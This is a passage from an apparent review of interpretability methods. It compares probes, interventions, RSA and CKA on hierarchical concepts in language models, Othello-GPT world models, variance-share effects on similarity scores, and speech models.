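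The clustering method always pairs items into a balanced binary tree, so the correct shape was fixed in advance and only the placement of the entities could be wrong. There are 315 possible placements, so a perfect result would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. The perfect result is still good evidence, although it comes from a single run. RSA on all 28 pairs would show how well the individual distances fit the tree, which the averages and clusters do not show.

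Sobotka and colleagues used invented names so that the models would have no associations with them from earlier text, and matched how often the facts at each level appeared. Each sequence that taught the shared properties named all eight entities in random order, so entities in the same category did not appear together more often than entities in different categories. The models must therefore have learned the arrangement from the properties the entities share.

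The control shows where the structure came from, but word counts could still explain the result. A table of how often each entity occurs with each property already contains the whole tree, so static word vectors trained on the same sentences would probably recover it too, and a language model may not be needed.

The models extended the categories to new facts. After learning a new property of one entity, they gave that property a higher probability for the other member of its lowest category than they gave to properties learned for more distant entities. This difference disappeared when the shared properties were left out of training. It was also smaller in larger models trained on the same facts, perhaps because they memorise individual facts faster. It faded within a few hundred steps once the facts stopped appearing. Sobotka and colleagues changed the training data and the prompts but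 not the activations, so they showed only a correlation between the arrangement and this behaviour.

### Is "bird" the vector for "animal" plus something new?

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for hierarchy in directions instead of distances. They estimated vectors for 957 concepts in Google's Gemma model and took the hierarchy from WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They added LLaMA-3 in the version published in 2025.

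They used the model's unembedding vectors, the fixed vectors it uses to turn its last activation into a score for each possible next token. They reasoned that pushing an activation from "bird" towards "fish" should change the type of animal without changing the probability that it is an animal. The vector for "bird" should therefore consist of the "animal" vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. For a parent concept p and its child w, the test is

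cos(v_w − v_p, v_p) ≈ 0

For example, if "animal" is (2, 0) and "bird" is (2, 1), their difference is (0, 1), which is at right angles to "animal". The tree with a separate direction for every link also has this property. In slides for the paper, Park and colleagues show path lengths in WordNet next to the cosine similarities between concept vectors, with shuffled vectors for comparison. RSA would turn this visual comparison into a score.

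The right angles may partly follow from how researchers estimate the vectors. Suppose the vector for a parent concept is the average of its children's vectors. The differences between the children and the parent then sum to zero, so their dot products with the parent average zero, whatever the vectors are. The estimates for Gemma need not be plain averages, but the vector for "animal" does come from words for particular animals. Shuffling the parents does not control for this. If an unrelated parent vector is as long as the child's, the cosine between that parent and the child-parent difference is about −0.71, so the real parents would give cosines closer to zero than shuffled ones even if they were only averages.

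An online critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the same patterns occur almost everywhere, including where they should not. The same objection applies to the claim that the members of a simple category, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or its equivalent in more dimensions), because almost any four vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are the corners of a tetrahedron.

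Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a different explanation, which extends the account of the circle of months. On average, words that are closer in WordNet occur together more often. They assume that the co-occurrence value M_ij depends only on the path length d between two words, and fit a curve to it. For a small tree in which organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish, the curve is

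f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235d)

The eigenvectors of this matrix follow the tree's branches. For example, one pattern is positive for every plant word, negative for every animal word and zero for "organism". Multiplying it by the matrix leaves "organism" at zero, because that word is equally far from both groups and their contributions cancel. Plant words stay positive because they are closer to one another than to animal words, and animal words stay negative for the same reason. With suitable weights for each level, the pattern is therefore an eigenvector.

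Its eigenvalue in this example is 2.7. The only larger eigenvalue, 3.5, belongs to a pattern with the same sign for all the words. The contrasts between flower and tree and between bird and fish each have an eigenvalue of 1.8. The main directions of variation thus separate broad categories before narrow ones.

Nava and Wyart tested this on many 15-word trees taken from WordNet. The leading directions in both static word vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the theory better than shuffled words did. They also ran the right-angle test on vectors computed from the fitted curve alone, without a language model, and the cosines were close to zero, much like Gemma's. The test therefore cannot show that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchy. The model could still have one, but co-occurrence would be enough to produce the result.

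The theory also predicts which distances RSA can measure reliably. The squared distance between two words is 2(f(0) − f(d)), or 2.8, 3.6, 3.8 and 3.9 for one, two, three and four steps. These values increase with the number of steps, so without noise the rank correlation would be perfect. But the last two differ by only 2%, so a little noise could reverse them. In a large tree most pairs are many steps apart, so the score could be low even if the model places close relatives correctly. Testing pairs within three steps separately would show whether it does.

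### Linear maps from child to parent

Each unembedding vector represents a single token, so longer names such as "Babe Ruth" don't have one. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied activations in intermediate layers, where longer names do have vectors. They used hierarchies of places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms, and kept only the relations the model already answered correctly.

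For each domain and level, the researchers estimated a linear map from the activation of a child, such as "Osaka", to that of its parent, "Japan". Running the map backwards from a parent gave a direction for its children, such as "part of Japan". They fitted and tested the maps on different main branches of each tree. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

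They measured accuracy as how often the correct parent's direction fitted a child best. They also edited activations, for example by subtracting "part of France" from the activation of "Paris" and adding "part of Germany". The edit succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. The table compares two of the four models on the same examples.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, interventions | Qwen3 14B, accuracy | Qwen3 14B, interventions |
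|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 70% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 53% | 12% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 88% | 64% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 52% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 75% | 53% | 80% | 12% |

Accuracy is fairly high in both models, but the interventions are much less reliable. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identify the right parent 80% of the time, but intervening with them changes the answer only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may not linearly encode the information it uses for prediction.

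In Llama 3.1 8B, a map fitted to one domain often identified parents in another with relatively high accuracy, but interventions with that map worked far less often outside its own domain than within it. For some pairs of domains, they almost never worked. The maps also used parts of the activation space that overlapped less between domains than within them. The model therefore does not seem to have a single "belongs to" direction for both cities and athletes.

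Sakata and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the hierarchies have a similar shape in all five domains. They could not compare domains with RSA or CKA, which require matched items, because a place such as Osaka has no counterpart among organisms. Instead, they used a method that compares clouds of points by features such as clusters and loops. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns sampled from ordinary text. However, the points for the hierarchies were directions computed through the maps, averaged and scaled to length 1, while the points for the nouns came directly from the activations. This difference in processing may explain some of the gap. Nouns grouped at random and put through the same maps would be a fairer baseline.

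The maps test one link at a time, so their results need not form a tree. For the Chinese city of Leping, Llama's activations indicated the wrong country, India, but the correct region, Eastern Asia. For the dolphin, they correctly indicated cetaceans at one level but wrongly indicated fish at the next.

### What distances and directions detect

The table compares the tests on four possible arrangements of Ann's family, with Ann's own vector moved away from the origin where the right-angle test requires it.

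| Arrangement | Spearman's rho with path length | Child adds a direction at right angles to the parent | Records who descends from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate direction for every link | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| One new direction for each generation | −0.43 | Yes | No |
| Positions in the two numbered lists | 0.38 | No | Yes |
| Surname only | 0.68 | No | No |

The right-angle test compares each child with its parent but does not compare siblings with each other. If everyone in a generation shares the same new direction, Ben and Carol have identical vectors but still pass. Similarly, a model could pass the test for categories by representing only how general each word is. A researcher can detect this by replacing each parent with another from the same level, since a parent drawn from the whole tree also changes the level.

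RSA would detect that Ben and Carol coincide because it compares every pair. But it gives the surname arrangement a higher score than the numbered lists, even though only the lists record descent. It also uses the whole activation, so it could miss a hierarchy that a linear map can easily recover. The linear maps worked best with about 150–250 dimensions, in models whose activations have several thousand dimensions.

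A researcher can run RSA on only the dimensions that a map uses, but must then fit the map on one part of the tree and compute the score on another. Otherwise, a flexible map could arrange the items into the expected tree even if the model does not. Sobotka and colleagues' invented entities would suit this test well if there were more than eight, because the researcher knows the whole tree and can also run the analysis on the model from before it learned the facts.

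## Does a model trained on game moves represent the board?

The invented entities in the previous section gave researchers full control over the structure, but there were only eight of them. A board game offers the same control with as many positions as a researcher wants, because a short program can compute the exact state of the board after any sequence of moves. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello to test whether a model that receives only a list of moves represents the board.

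In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs of their own colour on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. Discs stay on the same square for the whole game but can change colour many times.

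Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello. The model has 8 layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It receives no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are neighbours. The list of moves shows which squares have discs, but working out the discs' colours requires following every flip from the start of the game.

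One version of the model learned from about 140,000 championship games, in which experts played to win, and another from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The synthetic version's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained model. Memorised games cannot explain the synthetic version's low error rate, because it was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that starts with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the training data.

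### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. At layer 7, non-linear probes misclassified 1.7% of squares for the model trained on synthetic games, compared with 26.2% for an untrained model. For the model trained on championship games, their lowest error was 9.4%. Linear probes had errors above 20% at every layer, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a non-linear form.

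A linear probe that gets almost 80% of squares right does only slightly better than one that recognises empty squares but guesses the colour of every disc. About 53% of the squares were empty, so the guessing probe would be right about 76% of the time.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the problem to the labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. These labels suit the model's task because both players follow the same rules, so a model that tracks mine and yours can use one rule for legal moves instead of separate rules for black and white.

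The two sets of labels contain the same information once you know whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot convert one into the other. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc is "mine" if s · c = 1. To recover c from activations that encode s and s · c, a probe has to multiply the two, and a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum. A non-linear probe can approximate the product, which explains why Li and colleagues found the board even with the less suitable black–white labels. By the same reasoning, a linear black–white probe should work if trained and tested only on positions with black to move.

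Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own models in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and confirmed the effect of the labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) added a baseline that encodes which player placed each disc and when, but leaves out flips.

| Method | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, black–white–empty | 75.0% | 75.8% | 74.5% |
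| Non-linear probe, black–white–empty | 98.7% | – | 89.2% |
| Linear probe, mine–yours–empty | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Baseline without flips | – | – | 80–81% |

The linear black–white probe does worse than the baseline, so it provides no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear mine–yours probe closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Garg used only about 4,700 positions per square for training, fewer than the original study, which probably explains the lower accuracy of the non-linear probe. The smaller sample hardly reduced the accuracy of the linear mine–yours probe, as expected if the activations encode these labels in a simple form.

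Nanda and colleagues see the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Black and white describe this model's computation poorly, even though they are the obvious labels for someone looking at a board.

### Changing a disc inside the model

To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited its activations until their probe decoded a different state for one square, such as a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. This changes which moves are legal. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's N most likely moves, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out.

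The edit reduced the average number of prediction errors relative to the new board from 2.68 to 0.12. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

This is much stronger evidence than the interventions on cities in GPT-Neo, because general damage to the activations would not produce almost exactly the right set of new moves. The model also cannot have learned the moves for an impossible board by seeing that board in training.

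The edit had to cover several layers. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at one layer, but its original colour reappeared at the next, probably because that layer still had access to unedited activations from earlier moves. They got the best results by repeating the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last.

Nanda and colleagues edited the model's representation of the board using only vector addition. At each layer, they added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". This left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they removed a disc. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting it for one disc, as if the disc had not flipped, lowered the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

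But the model's representation of the board does not explain all of its predictions. From about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end of the game. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the represented board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The model therefore seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

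Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller models. Even one with a single layer and one attention head (the component that brings in information from other tokens) chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could recover much of the board from one-layer models, but editing the board representation did not change the predictions as expected. The edits did have the expected effect in a model with four layers and one head. In the 8-layer model, they worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probes were almost perfect.

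They conclude that shallow models encode the board without using it. But an edit made after the last layer comes too late for any layer to work out new legal moves, because only the final conversion into scores for each move remains. In a one-layer model, the only layer is also the last. The failed edits show that the final conversion does not depend on the board in the expected way, but the layer may still have used some information about the board.

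### What the labels do to RSA

RSA has no training step, so unlike a non-linear probe, it cannot compensate for unsuitable labels. A natural reference distance between two board positions is the number of squares whose labels differ, and this number can change greatly with the choice of labels.

Suppose there are 20 discs on the board, and black places a new one that flips three white discs. With black–white labels, 4 squares change: the new disc and the three flipped ones. Mine–yours labels depend on whose turn it is, which is black's before the move and white's after it. The 17 discs that did not flip therefore switch between "mine" and "yours". The three flipped discs stay "yours", because they were white on black's turn and are black on white's turn. Including the new disc, 18 squares change.

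A move that flips f of the n discs on the board changes f + 1 squares with black–white labels and n − f + 1 with mine–yours labels. Flipping more discs therefore increases the black–white distance and decreases the mine–yours distance.

Suppose two more moves follow, each adding a disc and flipping three of the original 20 discs, different ones each time. Let P0 be the position before the first move and P3 the position after the third.

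| Pair | Black–white distance | Mine–yours distance |
|---|---|---|
| P0–P1 | 4 | 18 |
| P1–P2 | 4 | 19 |
| P2–P3 | 4 | 20 |
| P0–P2 | 8 | 8 |
| P1–P3 | 8 | 8 |
| P0–P3 | 12 | 14 |

If a model's distances matched the mine–yours column perfectly, their Spearman correlation with the black–white column would be −0.75. A researcher who tested only black–white labels would conclude that the model does not represent the board, or even that it represents a reversed one.

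With positions from different games, RSA with black–white labels could give a score close to zero even if the model represented every disc correctly as mine or yours. Suppose 20 positions, ten with each player to move, are compared only on the m squares that have discs in all of them. If b of these discs differ in colour between two positions, the black–white distance is b, and the mine–yours distance is b when the same player is to move in both and m − b otherwise. Suppose also that the colours in different games are unrelated, so that b is above m/2 as often as below it. The 90 pairs with the same player to move then raise the correlation between the two distances and the other 100 lower it, which gives about (90 − 100)/190 = −0.05.

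The researcher can avoid this problem by testing only pairs of positions in which the same player is to move, because both sets of labels give the same distance for those pairs. The remaining pairs can then show which labels fit the model better.

Empty squares can cause the opposite error. Both sets of labels agree on which squares are empty, and positions from early and late in a game have very different numbers of discs. A model that encodes only which squares have discs, or perhaps only the move number, could score well on either reference. Comparing positions after the same number of moves removes the effect of the move number and, unless a player has had to pass, ensures that the same player is to move. Garg's baseline would be a good rival reference because it contains everything except the flips. A partial correlation could then measure how much the real board adds to the baseline.

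### Does agreement between models show agreement with the board?

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object to relying on probes because a probe may use spurious correlations, does not show how information is arranged overall, and misses relations such as which squares are close together. These are good reasons to use RSA to compare the activations with the board, but Yuan and Søgaard mainly compared models with one another.

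Seven language models were trained on Othello games: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the synthetic games, each model produced an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time.

They then learned a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. The supervised version used pairs of activations from the same step of the same game. For the unsupervised version, which used no pairs, they trained a second network to distinguish mapped activations from the other model's real ones, while training the map to make the two indistinguishable. A further procedure refined the result. The score was the average cosine similarity after mapping.

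The alignment scores ranged from 69% to 97%. The paper claims that all models reach "up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding", but its highest score, between Bart and Mistral, is 97.2%, and this is a cosine similarity, not an accuracy. "Grounding" is also misleading, because it normally means connecting symbols to something outside the text, and these scores compare models with each other rather than with a board.

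As in the Kennedy family example, all the models receive the same input. Their activations could be similar just because they encode the move number, the latest move or the set of occupied squares, whether or not they also encode the colours of the discs.

The models Yuan and Søgaard aligned were trained on only 20,000 games, and they also often made illegal moves. On synthetic games, Bart's next move was illegal 31.7% of the time and Mistral's 34.4%, yet this pair had the highest alignment score. The two models are therefore unlikely to share an accurate representation of the board.

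The same pair raises doubts about the score itself. On synthetic games, it scored 97.2% with the unsupervised map but only 79.1% with the supervised one. If the score measured how well corresponding steps match, the supervised map should do better, because only it had information about which steps correspond. A large component shared by all of a model's activations could also raise the cosine similarity, since a map can line up two such components without matching individual positions. A useful baseline would pair activations from different games at the same move number. If the score hardly fell, it would not reflect the positions on the board.

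Yuan and Søgaard also looked at how the models arrange the squares. In examples from their two best models, the square whose embedding was closest to that of the predicted move was next to the predicted square on the board. Li and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the weights of their probes, which formed a rough grid when plotted, although a jumbled version also appeared for an untrained model.

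RSA could turn these observations into a score by comparing the model's distances between the 60 playable squares (1,770 pairs) with their distances on the board. But static word vectors trained on the same move lists might score well too. A new disc always goes next to one of the opponent's discs, so neighbouring squares probably tend to appear close together in the lists. A high score would also not show whether the model represents which discs are on the squares.

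Yuan and Søgaard's own results include some evidence that the models don't represent the board accurately. When the models had to generate two moves in a row, error rates were 2.8–6.2% after training on all the synthetic games and 21.9–37.2% after training on all the championship games. Yuan and Søgaard attribute the difficulty to strategy and planning, but a move only had to be legal to count as correct. If the second move were as reliable as the first, the models trained on all the synthetic games should produce an illegal move in fewer than about 0.2% of pairs. A model that represents the board accurately should find the second move no harder, since a legal first move leads to another legal position. The models may not update the board reliably after their own moves, or the way they generated two moves at once may have caused the errors.

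### Accurate probes and incoherent maps

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can make legal moves and allow accurate probes without having a coherent model of the world. It illustrates the point about legal moves with a version of Connect Four in which the players go on until the grid is full. With seven columns of 1,000 squares, a model that has no information about the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

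Two proposed tests examine continuations beyond the next move. In the compression test, two sequences of moves lead to the same position, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different positions, so some continuations should be legal after only one of them. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct distinctions that the model makes.

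They tested both of Li and colleagues' Othello models and models trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Some taxi models learned from the shortest routes and others from random walks through the streets. The probe accuracy in the table is for squares on the board in Othello, as Li and colleagues measured it, and for the taxi's current intersection in Manhattan.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
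|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, synthetic games | 98% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 91% | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic Othello model passes both tests. It also has the most accurate probes, and Nanda and colleagues used it for their edits, so all three kinds of evidence indicate that it represents the board. The question isn't completely settled, since *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites work by jylin04 and others, which found that the model's representation of the game is fragmented.

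The other three models show that accurate probes are not enough to establish that a model has a coherent map. The taxi models nearly always predicted possible turns, and the probes usually found the right intersection. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from routes generated by the random-walk model, the map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets.

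The compression test is very strict, though, because a pair of sequences fails if just one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after the first sequence but not after the second. If every continuation had the same chance of disagreement, a chance of about 2% would produce a score of 0.50. Consistent with this, all of the random-walk model's routes remained valid when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its turns with random legal ones.

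The test also depends on a threshold, because a continuation counts as acceptable only if the model gives every move in it a probability above 1%. The 2026 verification paper criticises such thresholds as sensitive. This sensitivity probably matters most for the championship model. It learned to predict good moves, so it may give many legal but weak moves probabilities close to 1%, and small differences could then decide the result. The order of the moves may also reveal how strong the players are, which could lead the model to treat two routes to the same position differently.

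Detours are better evidence that the championship model has a problem, because each move is either legal or illegal. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the model's own, only 5% of its games remained legal, compared with 97% for the synthetic model. The shortest-route taxi model did almost as badly, with valid routes falling from 99% to 8%. The championship model may represent the board well enough for positions that experts reach, but not for unusual ones.

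Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models trained on ordinary text. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues determined the full arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21. It often classified a further statement as possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set. Each test used five such statements, and a single disagreement counted as failure, so a score of 0.21 is compatible with consistent answers to about 73% of the individual statements.

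RSA could apply the idea behind the compression test directly to activations. If two orders of moves lead to the same position, their reference distance is zero, so their activations should be closer together than those of positions that differ by a few discs. All the sequences should end with the same move, because the latest move probably affects the activation strongly. For the championship model, this would help show whether the activations lack an accurate board, or whether they contain one but move order also affects the predictions.

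## Why do probes and interventions disagree with similarity scores?

Probes can often recover a structure from activations even when the similarity score for that structure is low, as happened with colour words and cities. Flaws in a study can widen this gap between probe results and similarity scores, and the way people name colours probably helped the colour probe. But some gap would remain even with perfect data, because a probe can use a small part of each activation, while RSA compares whole activations.

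### A small share of the variance

Suppose 3 of an activation's 768 dimensions hold a colour's CIELAB coordinates, and the other 765 hold unrelated information, such as how common the word is. A linear probe can give the unrelated dimensions zero weight. If the three coordinates vary only slightly, the probe can give them larger weights to compensate. With enough training items and no noise in those three dimensions, the probe predicts the colour perfectly, however small their share of the activation's variance.

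RSA has no weights to adjust. The squared Euclidean distance between two items is a sum over dimensions, so it splits into two parts:

D = S + U

The squared distance between two items is the sum of S, which comes from the three structured dimensions, and U, which comes from the rest. The average squared distance is proportional to the variance, so if the structured dimensions account for a share s of the total variance, S makes up a share s of the average squared distance and U makes up 1 − s.

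The correlation between D and S depends on how much each part varies from pair to pair. Assume that both have the same relative spread c, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In units of the average distance, the standard deviation is then cs for S and c(1 − s) for U. If S and U are also uncorrelated across pairs, the covariance of D with S is just the variance of S, and c cancels:

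r = s / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

| Structure's share of the variance | Correlation with the structure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.97 |

The probe is perfect in every row, so a similarity score of 0.05 can come from a flawless colour space that makes up a small part of the activation.

If the relative spreads differ, with c_S for the structured part and c_U for the rest, the correlation is

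r = s·c_S / √(s²·c_S² + (1 − s)²·c_U²)

The relative spread of squared distances falls as the number of dimensions rises, because large and small differences average out. For normally distributed values with equal variance in k independent dimensions, the relative spread is √(2/k). A structure with 5% of the variance in three dimensions would score 0.29 if the rest were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, but only 0.03 if a single dimension held the rest. This is one reason standardising the dimensions can raise a score so much.

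The score also changes if the two parts, S and U, are correlated. With equal spreads, a 5% share and a correlation of 0.3, the score would be 0.35 instead of 0.05. Most of that would come from other information in the activation that varies with the structure, such as language or climate for cities. A modest score could therefore come from a small, exact map or from no map.

These figures are for Pearson's correlation on squared distances, and rank correlations will differ somewhat. If the structured and unrelated coordinates are uncorrelated across items, CKA with dot products gives the same results, except that it is biased upward in small samples.

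Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to train networks to solve a task in a new way, and considered penalising a network for having a high CKA with an earlier one. But the network could lower its CKA by keeping the old solution in a few dimensions and filling the others with irrelevant activity. They show that if the solution takes up k dimensions, enough such noise lowers CKA to at most about √(k/n) for n inputs, which is 0.1 for three dimensions and 300 inputs. A linear map can still recover the old activations perfectly from the new ones, so they instead penalised how well such a map worked.

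Qian and Pehlevan make the same claim for RSA, but their argument does not hold for the version of RSA they use, which compares distances by cosine without subtracting the mean. With three equally strong dimensions, that cosine would approach about 0.77 as the noise grows, whereas Pearson's correlation would fall to zero, as the formula above predicts.

A researcher can measure the variance share directly by reversing the probe's regression, predicting all 768 activation values from the colour's coordinates and computing how much of their total variance this explains on held-out items. If the actual RSA score is well below the one this share implies, the model probably distorts the structure, and if it is well above, something correlated with the structure is probably contributing.

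### Two features with the same job

The variance share would matter less if the information models rely on most also accounted for more of the variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this with small networks trained to output two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The features were independent, each determined one output, and the networks learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

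*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%. Both features are balanced yes–no properties, so the formula above can be extended to them. RSA would give the easy feature a score of at least 0.74 and the hard one at most about 0.10, provided that the remaining 45% of the variance is uncorrelated with both and has no greater relative spread.

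The order of learning explains part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, and it can represent the intermediate steps more strongly than the final answer. The gap disappeared only when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all the variance due to its four inputs.

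Other irrelevant properties also affected how much variance a feature took up. A feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output tended to take up more variance, as did features with more possible values. For example, the identity of a noun took up much more variance than whether it was singular or plural.

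The bias does not always favour the easier feature. In some image networks, an object's shape accounted for more of the variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour faster. In the small networks, one common training method combined with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. A low score therefore does not always belong to the harder feature, but the amount of variance is still a poor guide to a feature's importance.

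Lampinen and colleagues also checked that one of the networks used both features. They took the difference between the average activation with a feature present and with it absent, then added multiples of this difference to the activations or subtracted them. These edits could flip the network's answer about either feature for every test input. They didn't change its answer about the other feature, except when an edit along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. The hard feature was therefore just as easy to use despite its low share of the variance, and much smaller edits were enough to flip the answer about it.

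Reducing the activations to a few dimensions can hide such a feature completely. With only the two principal components that had the most variance, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. It rose above chance only with four or more components. Anyone who reduces activations to a few dimensions before looking for a map or a colour wheel could miss it for the same reason.

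The bias also affects comparisons between networks. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks that output both an easy and a hard feature with networks that output only one of them. The networks that output both looked very similar to those that output only the easy feature and very different from those that output only the hard one. In another comparison, networks that had all learned the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that had learned only easy features from the same inputs.

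The last result undermines the usual noise ceiling. If a researcher treats the agreement among the hard-feature networks as the highest score to expect, a network that computes none of the hard features could exceed it. This risk is smaller with different prompts to one language model, because the model stays the same.

### One readout or an average over many

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA can be understood as a comparison of linear readouts. With this result, we can state exactly how CKA differs from a probe.

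Let X hold the activations of n items, with the average item subtracted, and let z be a target with one number per item, such as longitude. They choose the readout weights w that maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − (b/2) wᵀw

The objective rewards agreement between the readout Xw and the target z, and penalises large weights. The best weights are w = Xᵀz/(bn), so the readout is Kz/(bn), where K = XXᵀ. For a second space Y, with L = YYᵀ, the readout is Lz/(bn). The dot product of the two readouts measures how well they agree, and it equals zᵀKLz up to a constant factor.

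If the items' target values are treated as uncorrelated random numbers with equal variance, the average of zᵀKLz over all possible targets is proportional to tr(KL). Dividing this average by the square root of the product of the corresponding averages for X with itself and Y with itself gives CKA.

CKA averages the agreement between readouts from the model and readouts from a map across all targets, and gives no special weight to the structure a researcher has in mind. Thirty cities allow 29 independent targets once the mean is removed, and latitude and longitude are only two of them. A model can support perfect readouts of both and still have a low CKA score if its readouts for the other targets are unrelated to those from the map.

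The readouts behind CKA also differ from those of an ordinary probe. Their penalty applies only to the weights, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance contributes a hundredth as much to the readout, whereas an ordinary regression would raise the weights to compensate. Harvey and colleagues show that if the penalty instead applies to the size of the output, the average becomes a score based on canonical correlation analysis, which ignores how much variance each direction has.

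That change removes the variance problem, but it again lets random vectors get a perfect score when they have enough dimensions, which is the problem that led Kornblith and colleagues to CKA. A probe avoids this only because researchers test it on held-out items. Both methods are reasonable, but they measure different things, and a researcher interested only in longitude gains little from averaging over every other target.

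### Trained and untrained speech models

Probes and similarity scores also disagree for reasons other than variance share. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) used both probes and RSA to test whether the activations of three speech models reflect phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Two of the models transcribe speech, one with a transformer and one with a recurrent network. The third, also recurrent, matches spoken captions to images. The study compared each model with an untrained copy that had random weights, because a good method should clearly separate the two.

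The study ran probes and RSA at two scales. The local tests used the activation for a few milliseconds of sound. A probe predicted the phoneme, and RSA measured how well the similarity between pairs of activations matched a reference score, which was 1 if the phonemes were the same and 0 if they were different. The global tests combined the activations over a whole utterance. A probe predicted which phonemes occurred in the utterance, and the RSA reference was based on how many edits it would take to turn one utterance's phoneme string into another's.

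| Test | Does it separate trained from untrained models? |
|---|---|
| Local probe | Clearly for the transformer, weakly for the recurrent models |
| Local RSA | Hardly at all |
| Global probe | Clearly |
| Global RSA | Clearly |

The methods disagreed at the local scale and largely agreed at the global one. Chrupała and colleagues suggest that the local RSA scores may be low because few pairs share a phoneme. Suppose pairs with the same phoneme are on average one standard deviation more similar than other pairs. The correlation would be 0.45 if half of the pairs matched, but only 0.15 if 1 in 40 did, as expected with 40 equally common phonemes. The model's activations would be equally informative in both cases. References that sort items into many small categories, such as countries, have the same problem.

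The local probe had a different weakness. Untrained recurrent networks mix each sound with the ones just before it, which apparently makes phonemes easier to predict from higher layers even though the network has learned nothing. A researcher who used only this probe to compare trained and untrained networks would have concluded that training has little effect on how recurrent models represent phonemes. If the researcher had compared the trained networks' scores only with chance, the same scores would have looked like strong evidence of learning.

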